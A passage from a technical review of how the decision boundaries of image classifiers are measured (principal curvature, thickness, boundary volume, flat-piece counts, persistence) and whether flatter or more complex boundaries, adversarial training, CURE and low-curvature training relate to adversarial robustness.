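Multiplying by $P$ removes the component along $n$. The eigenvalues of $S$ for directions along the boundary are the principal curvatures. Dividing by the gradient's length converts scores into distances. A short step of length $s$ along the tangent plane changes the score by about half the second derivative times $s^2$, and dividing that change by the slope gives the distance between the boundary and the plane. Multiplying the logits by 1,000 multiplies both $H$ and $\nabla F$ by 1,000, so the curvatures stay the same.

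A sphere provides a check. Let the correct class fill a ball of radius $R$, with $F(x) = R^2 - \|x\|^2$. On the boundary the gradient has length $2R$ and the Hessian is $-2I$, so

$$S = \frac{2P}{2R} = \frac{P}{R}.$$

Every direction along the sphere has curvature $1/R$. The value for the normal direction is zero, but this isn't a curvature of the surface. With this sign convention, curvature is positive where the boundary curves around the input and negative where it bulges towards the input.

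The calculation takes a lot of computing because the Hessian at each boundary point has about 9.4 million entries for a CIFAR-10 image and about 23 billion for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. Paiton and colleagues analysed 50 images, with ten boundary points each, on a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer image network. For a larger network, they used only ten images and eight directions.

Averaging the curvatures summarizes them in one number but can hide a few sharp bends. If the boundary has a curvature of 100 in one direction and is flat in the other 3,070, its mean curvature is only 0.03. A direction chosen at random along the boundary also has a curvature of 0.03 on average, so sampling random directions is a poor way to find sharp bends.

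Paiton and colleagues therefore also restrict the shape operator to chosen directions. If the rows of a matrix $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning a subspace, the eigenvalues of $QSQ^{\top}$ describe the bending within that subspace. They always lie between the smallest and largest principal curvatures. For a single direction halfway between a principal direction with curvature 10 and one with curvature 0, the curvature is 5. Using directions in which the boundary is close to the image, instead of random ones, focuses the measurement on the bends an attacker would meet.

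In the same paper, Paiton and colleagues argue that earlier formulas were wrong. A 2018 formula by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues omits the division by the gradient's length, so its values grow with the logits. Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 doctoral thesis includes the division but builds $P$ from the gradient itself instead of the unit normal. When the gradient is long, this magnifies the normal direction rather than removing it. On a ten-dimensional sphere of radius 10, where every curvature is 0.1, the thesis formula had an average error of about 150,000. Paiton and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier studies may still have computed correct values in practice.

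Their criticism of a third formula, which Poole and colleagues used in 2016, is less convincing. Apart from its sign, the formula is the shape operator given above. Its average error on the same sphere was 0.01, exactly what nine correct values of 0.1 and one zero would produce. The zero belongs to the normal direction, and dropping it leaves the right curvatures. Paiton and colleagues avoid the extra value by solving $F = 0$ for one coordinate in terms of the others, which leaves a matrix with one fewer row and column. On a smooth boundary, both methods give the same curvatures.

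The formula doesn't work well for ReLU networks because they are piecewise linear. Their Hessian is zero inside each piece and doesn't exist at the creases, where all the bending happens. The formula would therefore give zero curvature almost everywhere, even on a boundary that closely approximates a sphere. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues worked around this by comparing gradients a short distance apart, but the result depends on the distance. A very short step stays within one flat piece, and a long one averages over several creases.

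Paiton and colleagues instead trained networks with the ELU, which replaces the ReLU's flat half with an exponential curve. They report that this barely affected accuracy, with or without an attack. The ELU's second derivative still jumps at zero, but it exists everywhere else and is nonzero for negative inputs. Their curvature measurements strictly describe ELU networks, and they leave ReLU networks to future work.

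### The largest ball that fits

In their theorem on random directions, Fawzi and colleagues define curvature without derivatives, as $\kappa = 1/q$. Here $q$ is the radius of the largest ball that can touch the boundary without crossing it, taken at the point where that radius is smallest. Balls of any size can touch a flat boundary this way, so its curvature is 0, and a sphere of radius $R$ has curvature $1/R$.

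Under this definition, curvature is also high where parts of the boundary come close to each other. Suppose one class occupies two balls of radius 1 with a gap of 0.02 between them. Every principal curvature has magnitude 1, but the largest ball that fits into the gap at its narrowest point has radius 0.01, so $\kappa$ is 100. For the same reason, two flat boundaries that are close together have high curvature by this measure.

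Nobody can search the whole boundary of a deep network for the point where it curves most sharply, and that point may be far from any real image. Fawzi and colleagues examined two-dimensional slices instead. They also assumed that the boundary is smooth, but the boundary of a ReLU network has creases. No ball inside a crease can touch its tip, so the radius of curvature there is zero and the curvature is infinite.

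### Distances in many directions

A boundary's curvature doesn't reveal how far it is from an image, or in how many directions it is close. To find out, Paiton and colleagues search for a series of perturbations $\delta_1, \delta_2, \ldots$, each perpendicular to all the earlier ones. They find each by minimising

$$\frac{1}{L(x+\delta_m)} + c\,\|\delta_m\|,$$

where $L$ is the cross-entropy loss for the correct class. The label must be wrong, and every pixel value must stay between 0 and 1. The first term favours a wrong label and the second a short perturbation, with a binary search setting the weight $c$. The first perturbation approximates the boundary distance, and the later ones are usually longer. The search went up to 50 directions for each of 100 CIFAR-10 images. The researchers then drew 100 random directions from the space these perturbations span and located the boundary along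 each one, to see whether it recedes between the original directions.

If there are only two classes and the boundary is flat, the first perturbation points straight at the boundary, and every direction perpendicular to that perturbation runs parallel to the boundary, so the search would find nothing more. A long series of short perturbations therefore means that the boundary bends or that the boundaries of several classes are close. The length of the series also depends on the method, because the search takes the best available direction at each step without considering later steps. For example, fifty mutually perpendicular directions tilted equally towards one flat boundary would all reach it, at about seven times the minimum distance.

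Limits on pixel values are also a problem. Some earlier studies chose perpendicular vectors and then clipped any pixel value outside the permitted range, which can leave the vectors no longer perpendicular. For example, if a two-pixel image has values 0.9 and 0.5, the perturbations $(0.3, 0.3)$ and $(0.3, -0.3)$ are perpendicular, but clipping at 1 changes them to $(0.1, 0.3)$ and $(0.1, -0.3)$, which are not. When Paiton and colleagues repeated one such method on 100 images from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, no pair of vectors remained exactly perpendicular.

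Their own search stays within the permitted range, but in some random directions the boundary lies outside it. They left out these directions, which removed up to 60% of the directions for an ordinarily trained network and up to 40% for an adversarially trained one. The averages therefore probably understate the distance to the boundary. As with any attack, each measured distance is only an upper bound on the shortest available distance.

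### Thickness

Yang, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models*, measure the width of the zone beside the boundary in which the network is unsure. Let $g_{ij}(x)$ be the softmax probability of class $i$ minus that of class $j$. Take an image $x_r$ with label $i$ and an adversarial version $x_s$ with label $j$, and let $x(t) = t\,x_r + (1-t)\,x_s$ be the straight path between them. The boundary thickness is the average length of the part of this path on which $g_{ij}$ lies between two chosen values:

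$$\Theta = \mathbb{E}\left[\|x_r - x_s\| \int_0^1 \mathbf{1}\{\alpha < g_{ij}(x(t)) < \beta\}\,dt\right].$$

The authors set $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 0.75$, so the zone runs from a tie to a lead of 75 percentage points. They estimated the average from 320 images, using a 20-step PGD attack. The attack had an $\ell_2$ limit of 1, so the measured thickness cannot exceed 1.

For a two-class linear classifier with score $F(x) = w\cdot x + b$, the lead reaches 0.75 when $F = \ln 7 \approx 1.95$. If the path crosses the whole zone, the thickness is $\ln 7/\|w\|$, which is 0.19 when $\|w\| = 10$. Multiplying the logits by ten cuts the thickness to 0.019, but the boundary and its distance from every image stay the same. Thickness therefore measures how abruptly the probabilities change, which is closer to a Lipschitz constant than to the shape of the boundary.

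Boundary thickness was correlated with robustness in tests on CIFAR-10. The tests compared adversarially trained 18-layer networks, changing one training setting at a time, such as the learning rate or the penalty on large weights. Networks with thicker boundaries had higher robust accuracy and a smaller gap between training and test images. The average distance to the boundary along the attack direction didn't separate the more robust networks from the less robust ones. But a penalty on large weights can also shrink the logits, which thickens the boundary by this definition without moving it. The correlation could therefore partly reflect the scale of the logits. The tests also used PGD, not AutoAttack, to measure robustness.

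### The amount of boundary

A winding boundary has more surface than a straight one in the same region. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, estimate this surface, which they call the boundary volume, by thickening it into a tube. A formula that Hermann Weyl published in 1939 gives the volume of all points within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of a surface with area $A$:

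$$V(\varepsilon) = 2\varepsilon\left(A + \frac{\varepsilon^2 k_2}{3} + \cdots\right),$$

where $k_2$ depends on the curvature. For an ordinary sphere $A = 4\pi R^2$ and $k_2 = 4\pi$. If $\varepsilon$ is a tenth of the radius, the curvature term adds only a third of one percent, so dividing the tube's volume by $2\varepsilon$ gives the area almost exactly. The tube has to be much thinner in high dimensions. For a sphere in 3,072 dimensions, $\varepsilon$ must be small compared with $R/3072$.

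To estimate the tube's volume, Burfitt and colleagues draw 100,000 random points from a region, take an FGSM step of size $\varepsilon$ from each, and count the share that change label. This share resembles the boundary susceptibility probability, except that the points come from a chosen region rather than from the data. The sampling error doesn't grow with the number of dimensions. By a standard bound, the chance that the estimated share is off by 0.01 or more is about two in a billion.

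The choice of region matters more. One region is made up of small cubes around the training images, and another is made up of cubes around boundary points between training images of different classes. In most experiments each pixel value could vary by up to 0.2, or 51 brightness steps, so the samples are very noisy versions of the images. For convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 the limit was 0.05. Results from sampling the full range of possible images were too noisy to include.

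FGSM misses some nearby boundaries, so it tends to underestimate the volume, and it often fails far from the training data, where gradients can vanish. It also measures distance in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, whereas Weyl's formula uses $\ell_2$. Burfitt and colleagues argue that for randomly oriented flat boundaries in high dimensions, the ratio between the two distances is nearly constant, so the substitution only rescales the result. But trained boundaries aren't randomly oriented. For CIFAR-10 images, the ratio can range from 1, when the score depends on a single pixel value, to about 55, when it depends equally on all of them.

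The experiments compared small networks trained with different rates of dropout, a technique that switches off randomly chosen units during training, with ten networks at each setting. The data were MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, which contains pictures of clothing. In convolutional networks, the volume around the training images was smallest at or near the dropout rate with the best test accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST, for example, the volume was smallest at a rate of about 0.3, and accuracy peaked between 0.3 and 0.4. The volume between classes generally rose with dropout, so smaller volume went with higher accuracy only around the training images.

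Results for fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from all units in the previous layer, were less consistent. On MNIST, the smallest volume around the training images again roughly coincided with the best accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST, that volume fell steadily as dropout increased, and accuracy peaked where the volume between classes was largest. On CIFAR-10, average accuracy had three small peaks, each at a low point of the average volume between classes. Both volume curves were noisy, so a turning point in one of them could easily fall near the best accuracy by chance. The study used FGSM only to detect the boundary and did not test robust accuracy.

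Another way to measure how much boundary a ReLU network has is to count the boundary's flat pieces. Piwek, Klukowski and Hu (2023) count them exactly in *Exact Count of Boundary Pieces of ReLU Classifiers*. They rewrite the network's score as the difference of two functions, each the maximum of several linear functions. The boundary is where the two maxima are equal. For example, in one dimension, the boundary of $F(x) = \max(x, -x) - 1$ consists of the points $x = 1$ and $x = -1$.

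The method turns each linear function $ax + b$ into a point $(a, b)$. Here the first maximum gives the points $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$, and the second gives $(0, 1)$. A string stretched over the top of the three points forms two edges, each joining a point from one maximum to a point from the other. Each such edge corresponds to one piece of the boundary, so the method correctly counts two pieces. The number of points grows so quickly with network size and input dimension that the method is impractical for large networks.

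Piwek and colleagues tested the count of boundary pieces on artificial data with two input dimensions. On a spiral-shaped task, ordinary training produced 377 pieces on average, training with random noise 272, and adversarial training 259. Accuracy under Gaussian noise was 94.3%, 98.1% and 98.9% respectively. Most of that difference was already present without noise, where accuracy was 93.6%, 99.2% and 99.4%. They did not measure robustness to adversarial perturbations. They also acknowledge that the count ignores the size and arrangement of the pieces. A polygon with 100 sides has 25 times as many pieces as a square but is much closer to a smooth circle.

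### Measurements from labels alone

Two further methods need only the predicted label, so gradient masking cannot mislead them. The simpler one adds random noise and checks how often the label survives. Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Classification*, draw points $x'$ from a Gaussian distribution centred on an image $x$, with standard deviation $\sigma$ for each pixel value. The $\gamma$-persistence of $x$ is the largest $\sigma^*$ for which

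$$P\left(x' \text{ has the same label as } x\right) \ge \gamma \quad \text{for every } \sigma < \sigma^*.$$

Usually, $\gamma$ is set to 0.7 and $\sigma^*$ is found by repeatedly halving an interval. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the method needs more samples because label changes become rare.

Persistence depends on both the boundary's distance from the image and its shape. If a flat boundary lies at distance $t$, only the noise component pointing towards it matters, and the 0.7-persistence is $t/0.524$, or about $1.9t$. If the boundary is instead a sphere of radius $t$ centred on the image, the total length of the noise matters. With 3,072 pixel values, the persistence is only about $0.018t$. Persistence can therefore differ about a hundredfold between boundaries at the same distance. Like any test that uses random noise, persistence can also miss the few directions in which the boundary is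 very close.

Two points at equal distances on opposite sides of a flat boundary have the same persistence, so a difference in their persistence would indicate that the boundary curves. For VGG16, an older ImageNet network, Bell and colleagues found an average 0.7-persistence of 0.0146 for goldfinch photographs and 0.0011 for adversarial versions of them. They suggest that the boundary curves in favour of the original class. But adversarial images often lie just beyond the boundary, so the averages also reflect a difference in distance. The pattern was also reversed in a very simple MNIST network with a strong penalty on large weights, where adversarial images had an average persistence of 12.22 and ordinary ones 1.92.

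Sun (2025), in *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack*, estimates curvature as a by-product of an attack that uses only labels. The attack tries small random steps around a known boundary point. It averages these steps, with a plus sign for those that reach a wrong label and a minus sign for the rest, to get a rough normal. The image, the boundary point and this normal define a plane, in which the attack finds a second boundary point. Sun then treats the boundary between the two points as an arc of a circle. Many circles pass through both points, and each has its own nearest point to the image. The attack searches along the curve formed by these nearest points for a third point, where the curve meets the real boundary. The curvature estimate is the inverse radius of the circle through all three points.

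The method scales distances so that the image is one unit from the first boundary point. A boundary with a radius of curvature of 10 therefore gives an estimate of 0.1 when the original distance is 1, and 0.2 when it is 2. The rough normal also introduces error. Cutting a sphere off-centre produces a smaller circle, so a plane that misses the true normal makes the boundary look more curved than it is. When the initial number of queries to the network rose from 10 to 40, the angle between the rough normal and one estimated within the plane fell from about 48 degrees to about 38. The average logarithm of the estimated curvature fell from 1.79 to 1.49, which is consistent with this bias. Sun discarded estimates above 1,000 as unreliable.

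The table compares the measures. Changing the units of the input changes every measure except the piece count and the curvature from labels, so the scale column refers only to the scale of the logits.

| Measure | Local or global | Needs gradients | Changes with the scale of the logits | Tested against robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal curvatures | Local, at one boundary point | Yes, including second derivatives | No | Yes, with ordinary and adversarially trained networks |
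| Inscribed-ball curvature | Global | No | No | Only in theory, for random compared with worst-case perturbations |
| Perpendicular distances | Local, around one image | Yes | No | Yes, since they measure boundary distance directly |
| Boundary thickness | Local, averaged over images | Yes, for the attack | Yes | Yes, with PGD and attacks transferred from another network |
| Boundary volume | Total over a chosen region | Yes, for FGSM | Not in principle, but large logits can make FGSM fail | No |
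| Number of flat pieces | Global | No, but needs all the weights | No | Only with Gaussian noise, in two dimensions |
| Persistence | Local, around one image | No | No | Compared on ordinary and adversarial images, not with robust accuracy |
| Curvature from labels | Local, between two boundary points | No | No | Yes, with published robust accuracy |

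## What do the boundaries of trained networks look like?

Near an ordinary photograph, the decision boundary of a trained network is almost flat in most directions and bends noticeably in only a few. After adversarial training, it lies farther from the photograph and bends less. Both findings come from a few networks, mostly trained on CIFAR-10. Researchers agree less about the boundary as a whole. Some argue that a robust network needs a more complicated boundary than an ordinary one, while others have measured simpler boundaries in robust networks.

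### A few curved directions

In an early set of measurements, *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017) first examined whether each class occupies one region or many scattered ones. The researchers took pairs of points to which an ImageNet network gave the same label and searched for a path between them along which the label never changed. They started with a straight line. If its midpoint had another label, they moved it back into the region by the shortest route they could find, then repeated the process on each half. They found a path for all 3,000 pairs, including those in which one point was a random image that an attack had pushed into the class. A class therefore seems to occupy one connected region. The regions were not convex, though. A random mixture of two images from a region stayed inside it about 80% of the time, but a mixture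 of five or more usually did not.

The researchers then measured principal curvatures for two small CIFAR-10 networks, at the boundary point nearest to each of 1,000 images. Most of the curvatures were close to zero. Among the rest, negative values outweighed positive ones, so on average the boundary bulged towards the image. An attacked image lies just across the boundary, so the same bulge points away from it and the average curvature is positive. The sign of the average curvature alone distinguished original from attacked images with 93% to 97% accuracy. (The table with these figures reverses the signs given in the text, probably because it subtracts the class scores in the opposite order.) The method also worked on larger ImageNet networks, but less well when the attack moved images farther past the boundary.

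The sharply curved directions were largely the same for different images. Fawzi's group extracted 200 common directions from boundary points near 100 training images, and the boundary near other images also curved strongly along them. The leading directions looked like small patches of stripes. For one of the networks, the projection of an adversarial perturbation onto the span of these 200 directions had 64% of the perturbation's length, compared with 10% for the difference between two photographs and 25% for random noise, the value expected by chance ($\sqrt{200/3072} \approx 0.25$). Noise confined to the 200 directions also changed far more labels than equally strong noise perpendicular to them.

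Fawzi and colleagues concluded that a network is most vulnerable along the directions in which its boundary curves. Their experiment shows that the vulnerable and curved directions coincide, but not that the curvature causes the vulnerability. A network that responds strongly to a striped pattern could have a boundary that is both close to the input and curved in the direction of that pattern. The exact curvature values are also uncertain, because the paper prints the same faulty projection formula as Moosavi-Dezfooli's later thesis.

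### Distances along 50 directions

Paiton and colleagues made much more detailed measurements in 2026. They used ResNet-50 and the much larger WideResNet-70-16, training one version of each ordinarily and another adversarially with perturbations of size 0.5. The networks correctly labelled all 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten per class, and the search for perpendicular perturbations reached its full 50 directions for each.

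The paper lists accuracies at several perturbation lengths. Dividing these by the accuracy on unaltered images gives the number of images, out of 100, for which the search found a wrong label within each $\ell_2$ distance:

| Distance | Ordinary network, 1st direction | Ordinary network, 10th direction | Adversarially trained, 1st direction | Adversarially trained, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
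| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

A perturbation of length 0.25, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by about one brightness step. A perturbation of this length is enough to cross the ordinary network's boundary along the first direction for almost every image, and along the tenth for 89 images. The perturbations needed to cross the boundary become visible at about the 20th direction for the adversarially trained network, but only beyond the 50th for the ordinary one.

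A single flat boundary is unlikely to have produced these distances. For at least 43 of the images, the first perturbation on the ordinary network was longer than 0.1 and the tenth was no longer than 0.25. Distances usually grow from one direction to the next, so all ten were probably within 0.25. A flat boundary can lie within that distance along ten perpendicular directions only if its nearest point is at most $0.25/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.08$ away. If the boundary were flat, the search would therefore have missed a point at least 20% closer than the nearest one it found. More likely, the boundary bends or several classes border on the image's region.

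The boundary distance also changed smoothly between the perpendicular directions, growing fastest over the first few dimensions of the subspace and more slowly after that. Paiton and colleagues take this as evidence against two older ideas, that adversarial images sit in isolated pockets and that the boundary reaches images through sharp spikes. The evidence is good for the 50 directions they searched, but those directions are less than 2% of the 3,072 available and were chosen because the boundary was close.

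### Adversarial training flattens the boundary

Paiton's group found both positive and negative curvature at every boundary point they measured. For the ordinary network, the average curvature near images tended to be negative, as in the 2017 study. The boundary curved much more within the subspace of closest directions, where an attacker would go, than within random subspaces. The average curvature was also higher between a photograph and its adversarial version than between two photographs.

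Adversarial training flattened the boundary in both places, and more strongly near the images. In random subspaces, the difference between the ordinary and adversarially trained networks was much smaller. The measured distances clearly increased with adversarial training, although the paper's abstract could be read to mean that it reduces distance as well as curvature.

The design of the network mattered much less. The two ordinarily trained networks had very similar boundary distances. The adversarially trained WideResNet had larger distances than the adversarially trained ResNet-50, which Paiton and colleagues attribute more to differences in the training recipe than to the design. Both gaps were much smaller than the gap between ordinary and adversarial training. The comparison is narrow because both designs are convolutional networks from the same family, the curvature results for the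 larger one come from only ten images, and there was only one network for each combination of design and training method on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, where the researchers trained five copies of each network, distances varied less between copies than between images.

Mickisch and colleagues also found that training affects the distance from images to the decision boundary. They tracked this distance during training with DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly approximates the network as linear and steps to the approximate boundary. On Fashion-MNIST, the average distance jumped during the first pass through the training data and then declined for most of the next 39, even while test accuracy was still improving. The decline was much weaker when PGD adversarial images made up half of each training batch. On MNIST, the average $\ell_2$ distance rose slightly under adversarial training and was nearly twice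 that of the ordinarily trained network. The architecture was the same under both kinds of training, so the small distances after ordinary training can't be due to a lack of capacity. The PGD attack limited perturbations in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, so the gain also carried over to the $\ell_2$ norm.

The linear pieces of ReLU networks provide related evidence. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, the same change in the input crossed up to five times fewer pieces in robustly trained networks than in ordinary ones. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) links a drop late in training in the number of pieces near the training data to higher robustness, and cites earlier work in which the creases between pieces gathered around the decision boundary. These counts describe the network's output rather than its boundary, and the output can be nearly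 linear around an image even when the boundary farther out has many creases.

None of these results shows that flatness makes a network robust, because adversarial training changes the boundary distance, the curvature and the steepness of the output together. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* points out that having fewer linear pieces could contribute to robustness, result from it, or share a cause with it. Training methods that penalise curvature directly are a better test. The curvature results also cover only small images and ELU networks.

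### The case for more complicated boundaries

Several researchers have argued that ordinary boundaries are too simple. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (2019) constructs tasks in which a simple classifier is accurate, even under random noise, but every simple classifier is vulnerable to attack. Robust classifiers exist for these tasks, but they are more complex, in some cases exponentially so. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of linear pieces a boundary needs to reach the best possible accuracy using that feature. When the training data contained both simple and complex features, networks relied on the simple ones, even where a boundary that used both would have been farther from the data.

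Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, give an example in the plane where one class consists of discs centred on the points $(i, i)$ and the other of discs centred on $(i+1, i)$, for whole numbers $i$. The straight line $x_1 - x_2 = 0.5$ separates the classes, but it passes only $0.5/\sqrt2 \approx 0.354$ from each centre. A staircase-shaped boundary halfway between neighbouring centres stays 0.5 away. If the discs have a radius of 0.3, a perturbation of length 0.1 can move some points across the line but none across the staircase.

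The researchers use "complex" to mean that the boundary looks more winding, and they stress that it need not be complex in the statistical sense. The usual statistical measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. For straight lines in a plane, it is three. The family in the proof has a VC dimension of one because it contains only a checkerboard pattern, which includes the staircase, and the reverse of that pattern.

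Experiments on two-dimensional data gave similar results. Three ordinarily trained networks of different sizes had much simpler boundaries than a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each point the label of the closest training example, so its boundary lies halfway between the classes. On the staircase data, adversarial training produced the most winding boundary and the largest distances. The comparison was made by eye from plots.

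For photographs, the evidence is less direct. Sanyal and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, whose images carry both a fine label, such as a particular animal, and a coarse label for a group of related classes. A network trained on the fine labels, with its logits then summed within each group, made fewer errors under attack than one trained directly on the coarse labels. They had expected this because finer labels force the network to separate groups of images that it could otherwise lump together, but they did not measure the boundary. *Robustness from Simple Classifiers* (2020) reports the opposite pattern. Among classifiers compared on the same question, such as whether an image contains a dog, those that had learned a more complex task with more classes were easier to fool. The results on finer labels are therefore weak evidence for either side.

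### A boundary can be flatter near images and more complicated overall

The curvature studies describe the boundary near images, while the argument about complexity concerns the whole boundary. An extension of the staircase example shows that a robust boundary can be flatter near images but more complicated overall.

For three discs of radius 0.3 from each class ($i = 1, 2, 3$), a shallow circular arc of radius 20 can separate the classes, and so can the straight line. The staircase needs five flat segments and four corners. Rounding each corner with a radius of 0.1 makes the boundary smooth without bringing it any closer to the centres.

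| Boundary | Distance from the centres | Curvature at the nearest points | Greatest curvature anywhere | Corners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.354 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shallow arc | 0.31 to 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Rounded staircase | 0.5 | 0 | 10 | 4 |

If ordinary training produced the arc and adversarial training produced the staircase, adversarial training would move the boundary away from the data and make it flatter at the points nearest the data, as Paiton and colleagues found on CIFAR-10. From four of the six centres, the staircase is also 0.5 away in a perpendicular direction, and it is flat there too. But the staircase has more pieces and much sharper bends than the arc, as Sanyal and colleagues would expect, and its bends lie where there are no data.

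### Do robust image classifiers have more complicated boundaries?

Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones (2022), in *Comparing Complexities of Decision Boundaries for Robust Training*, looked for such bends in real networks. They define complexity as the number of linear segments in the boundary, but infer it from the network's labels instead of counting segments. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they take the 3,072 nearest images from another class, which a single flat boundary can separate from the image. They compute the weighted average of these neighbours that lies closest to the image. If a network labels all the neighbours correctly but gives this average the same label as the image, its boundary must bend, because a flat boundary with all the neighbours on one side has every weighted average of them on that side too.

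In 132 cases, the blend was closer to the image than half the smallest distance between any two training images of different classes. Kienitz and colleagues tested 13 robust networks from the RobustBench leaderboard on these blends, along with the same designs retrained in the ordinary way. In the four pairs the paper describes in detail, the robust networks gave 79% to 94% of the blends the same label as the image, while the ordinary ones did so for 50% to 62%. The researchers conclude that robust networks have more complex boundaries.

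That conclusion is stronger than the test allows. The test covers 132 places, and an ordinary network could have many more bends elsewhere. The argument also requires the network to correctly label every neighbour that contributes to the blend, but robust networks get some training images wrong. In the experiments of Sanyal and colleagues, a ResNet-50 adversarially trained with perturbations of up to 0.25 mislabelled about 3% of the CIFAR-10 training images, and one trained with perturbations of up to 1 mislabelled 14%. If one of those images contributes to the blend, the boundary may not need to bend. Most of the blends were also blurred pictures without a recognisable object, so it is unclear which label they should have.

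The result also depends on the size of the attack. The closest blend was 0.578 from its image in the $\ell_2$ norm, so the method does not prove that any extra bends are necessary at the usual $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5. The $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255 allows perturbations with a greater $\ell_2$ length, and some of the blends fall within that limit.

The only exact counts suggest the opposite. Besides the spiral task, Piwek and colleagues trained networks on nine clusters of points in a three-by-three grid. Adversarial training lowered the average number of boundary pieces from 43 to 36. Accuracy without noise was 100% for both methods, so the simpler boundary was not just a by-product of better accuracy, as it might have been on the spiral. Yet the sum of the squared weights rose from 57 to 73, so the size of the weights is a poor guide to the boundary's complexity.

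The disagreement goes beyond definitions, since the number of flat pieces goes up in the staircase example and down in the cluster experiment. The data probably explain the difference. An almost straight boundary is accurate on the staircase data, so any bends that increase the distance add flat pieces. On the clusters and the spiral, an accurate boundary has to wind, but adversarial training can remove unnecessary kinks.

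Mislabelled and unusual training images cause some of these kinks. Sanyal and colleagues prove that a classifier that fits every training label, including wrong ones, must be vulnerable wherever mislabelled examples lie close to typical inputs. They also gave random labels to 15% of the MNIST training images, about 9,000. An ordinary network fitted every label, while an adversarially trained one failed to fit 997, of which 994 had been randomised. It still fitted most of the random labels, so adversarial training prevents only some of these kinks. *The Easy Path to Robustness* (2025) shows a similar effect in two-dimensional data with correct labels. When the training data included clusters that were hard to classify, the boundary curved more around them, and the network became less robust on the easy examples.

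Adversarial training can therefore remove bends around awkward examples while adding bends that keep the boundary away from other examples. Counting the bends exactly is impractical for networks that classify photographs, so it is not known which effect is larger on CIFAR-10.

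## Does smoothing a network make it harder to attack?

Smoothing can make a network harder to attack, but the benefit depends on which property is smoothed. Training penalties that shrink the slope of the loss around images protect the network, while lowering only the curvature helps very little. Two other methods, limiting the Lipschitz constant and averaging over noise, provide a proven minimum distance from each image to the decision boundary.

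### CURE

Adversarial training lowers the curvature of the loss. To test whether lower curvature causes the robustness or merely accompanies it, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues lowered the curvature directly, without training on adversarial images. Their method, CURE, is based on the quadratic bound described earlier, in which higher curvature means a smaller guaranteed radius.

Computing the full Hessian $H$ of the loss for every training image would be far too slow. CURE instead compares the gradient at the image with the gradient a short step away. For a step of length $h$ in direction $z$,

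$$Hz \approx \frac{\nabla\ell(x+hz)-\nabla\ell(x)}{h}.$$

If the gradient barely changes along the step, the loss is nearly linear in that direction. Only a few directions have high curvature, and the gradient tends to point along them, so CURE uses a single direction, the sign of the gradient scaled to unit length. It then minimises

$$\ell(x) + \gamma\,\|\nabla\ell(x+hz)-\nabla\ell(x)\|^2 .$$

The step $h$ must be large enough to cross from one linear piece of a ReLU network into another. The researchers started with ordinarily trained networks and applied the penalty for 20 passes through the data, raising $h$ from 0 to 1.5 over the first five.

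The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, with and without a 20-step PGD attack at the $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255. The figures for adversarial training are the ones Mądry's group had published.

| Network and test | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, attacked | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet-28×10, clean | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
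| WideResNet-28×10, attacked | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, CURE raised accuracy from 0.9% to 28.4% under a ten-step attack with perturbations limited to 12/255. The published figure for adversarial training was 33%. CURE's penalty takes two gradient computations per training step, while a strong attack during adversarial training takes about ten.

The gain on CIFAR-10 held up under the stronger attacks tested. With 100 PGD steps, the larger network's accuracy fell only from 41.4% to 41.1%. Under SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient from the network's outputs, its accuracy was 44.5%. If CURE had merely masked the gradients, SPSA should have lowered accuracy more than PGD did. These tests predate AutoAttack, which might lower the accuracy further.

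Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes networks robust by reducing curvature. But a penalty on changes in the gradient can also shrink the gradient. On a training image that the network already fits well, the gradient is close to zero, so the penalty mostly acts on the gradient a short step away. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of lower curvature from that of a smaller gradient.

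### Low-curvature networks

Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, came closer to separating curvature from steepness. They divide the size of the Hessian by the length of the gradient and call the result normalised curvature. Multiplying the loss by a constant doesn't change this ratio, so a steep loss can have low normalised curvature if it is nearly straight.

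They limit it layer by layer. For two functions of one variable, $f(x) = f_2(f_1(x))$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{f''}{f'} = \frac{f_1''}{f_1'} + f_1'\,\frac{f_2''}{f_2'} .$$

Each layer adds its normalised curvature, multiplied by the slopes of the layers before it. If a network has two layers with normalised curvatures of 2 and 5, and the first has a slope of 3, the total is at most $2 + 3\times5 = 17$. Reducing that slope to 1 lowers the bound to 7. The bound for real networks has the same form, with an extra factor for the width of each layer. It holds for every input, so training can lower it without measuring curvature at any image.

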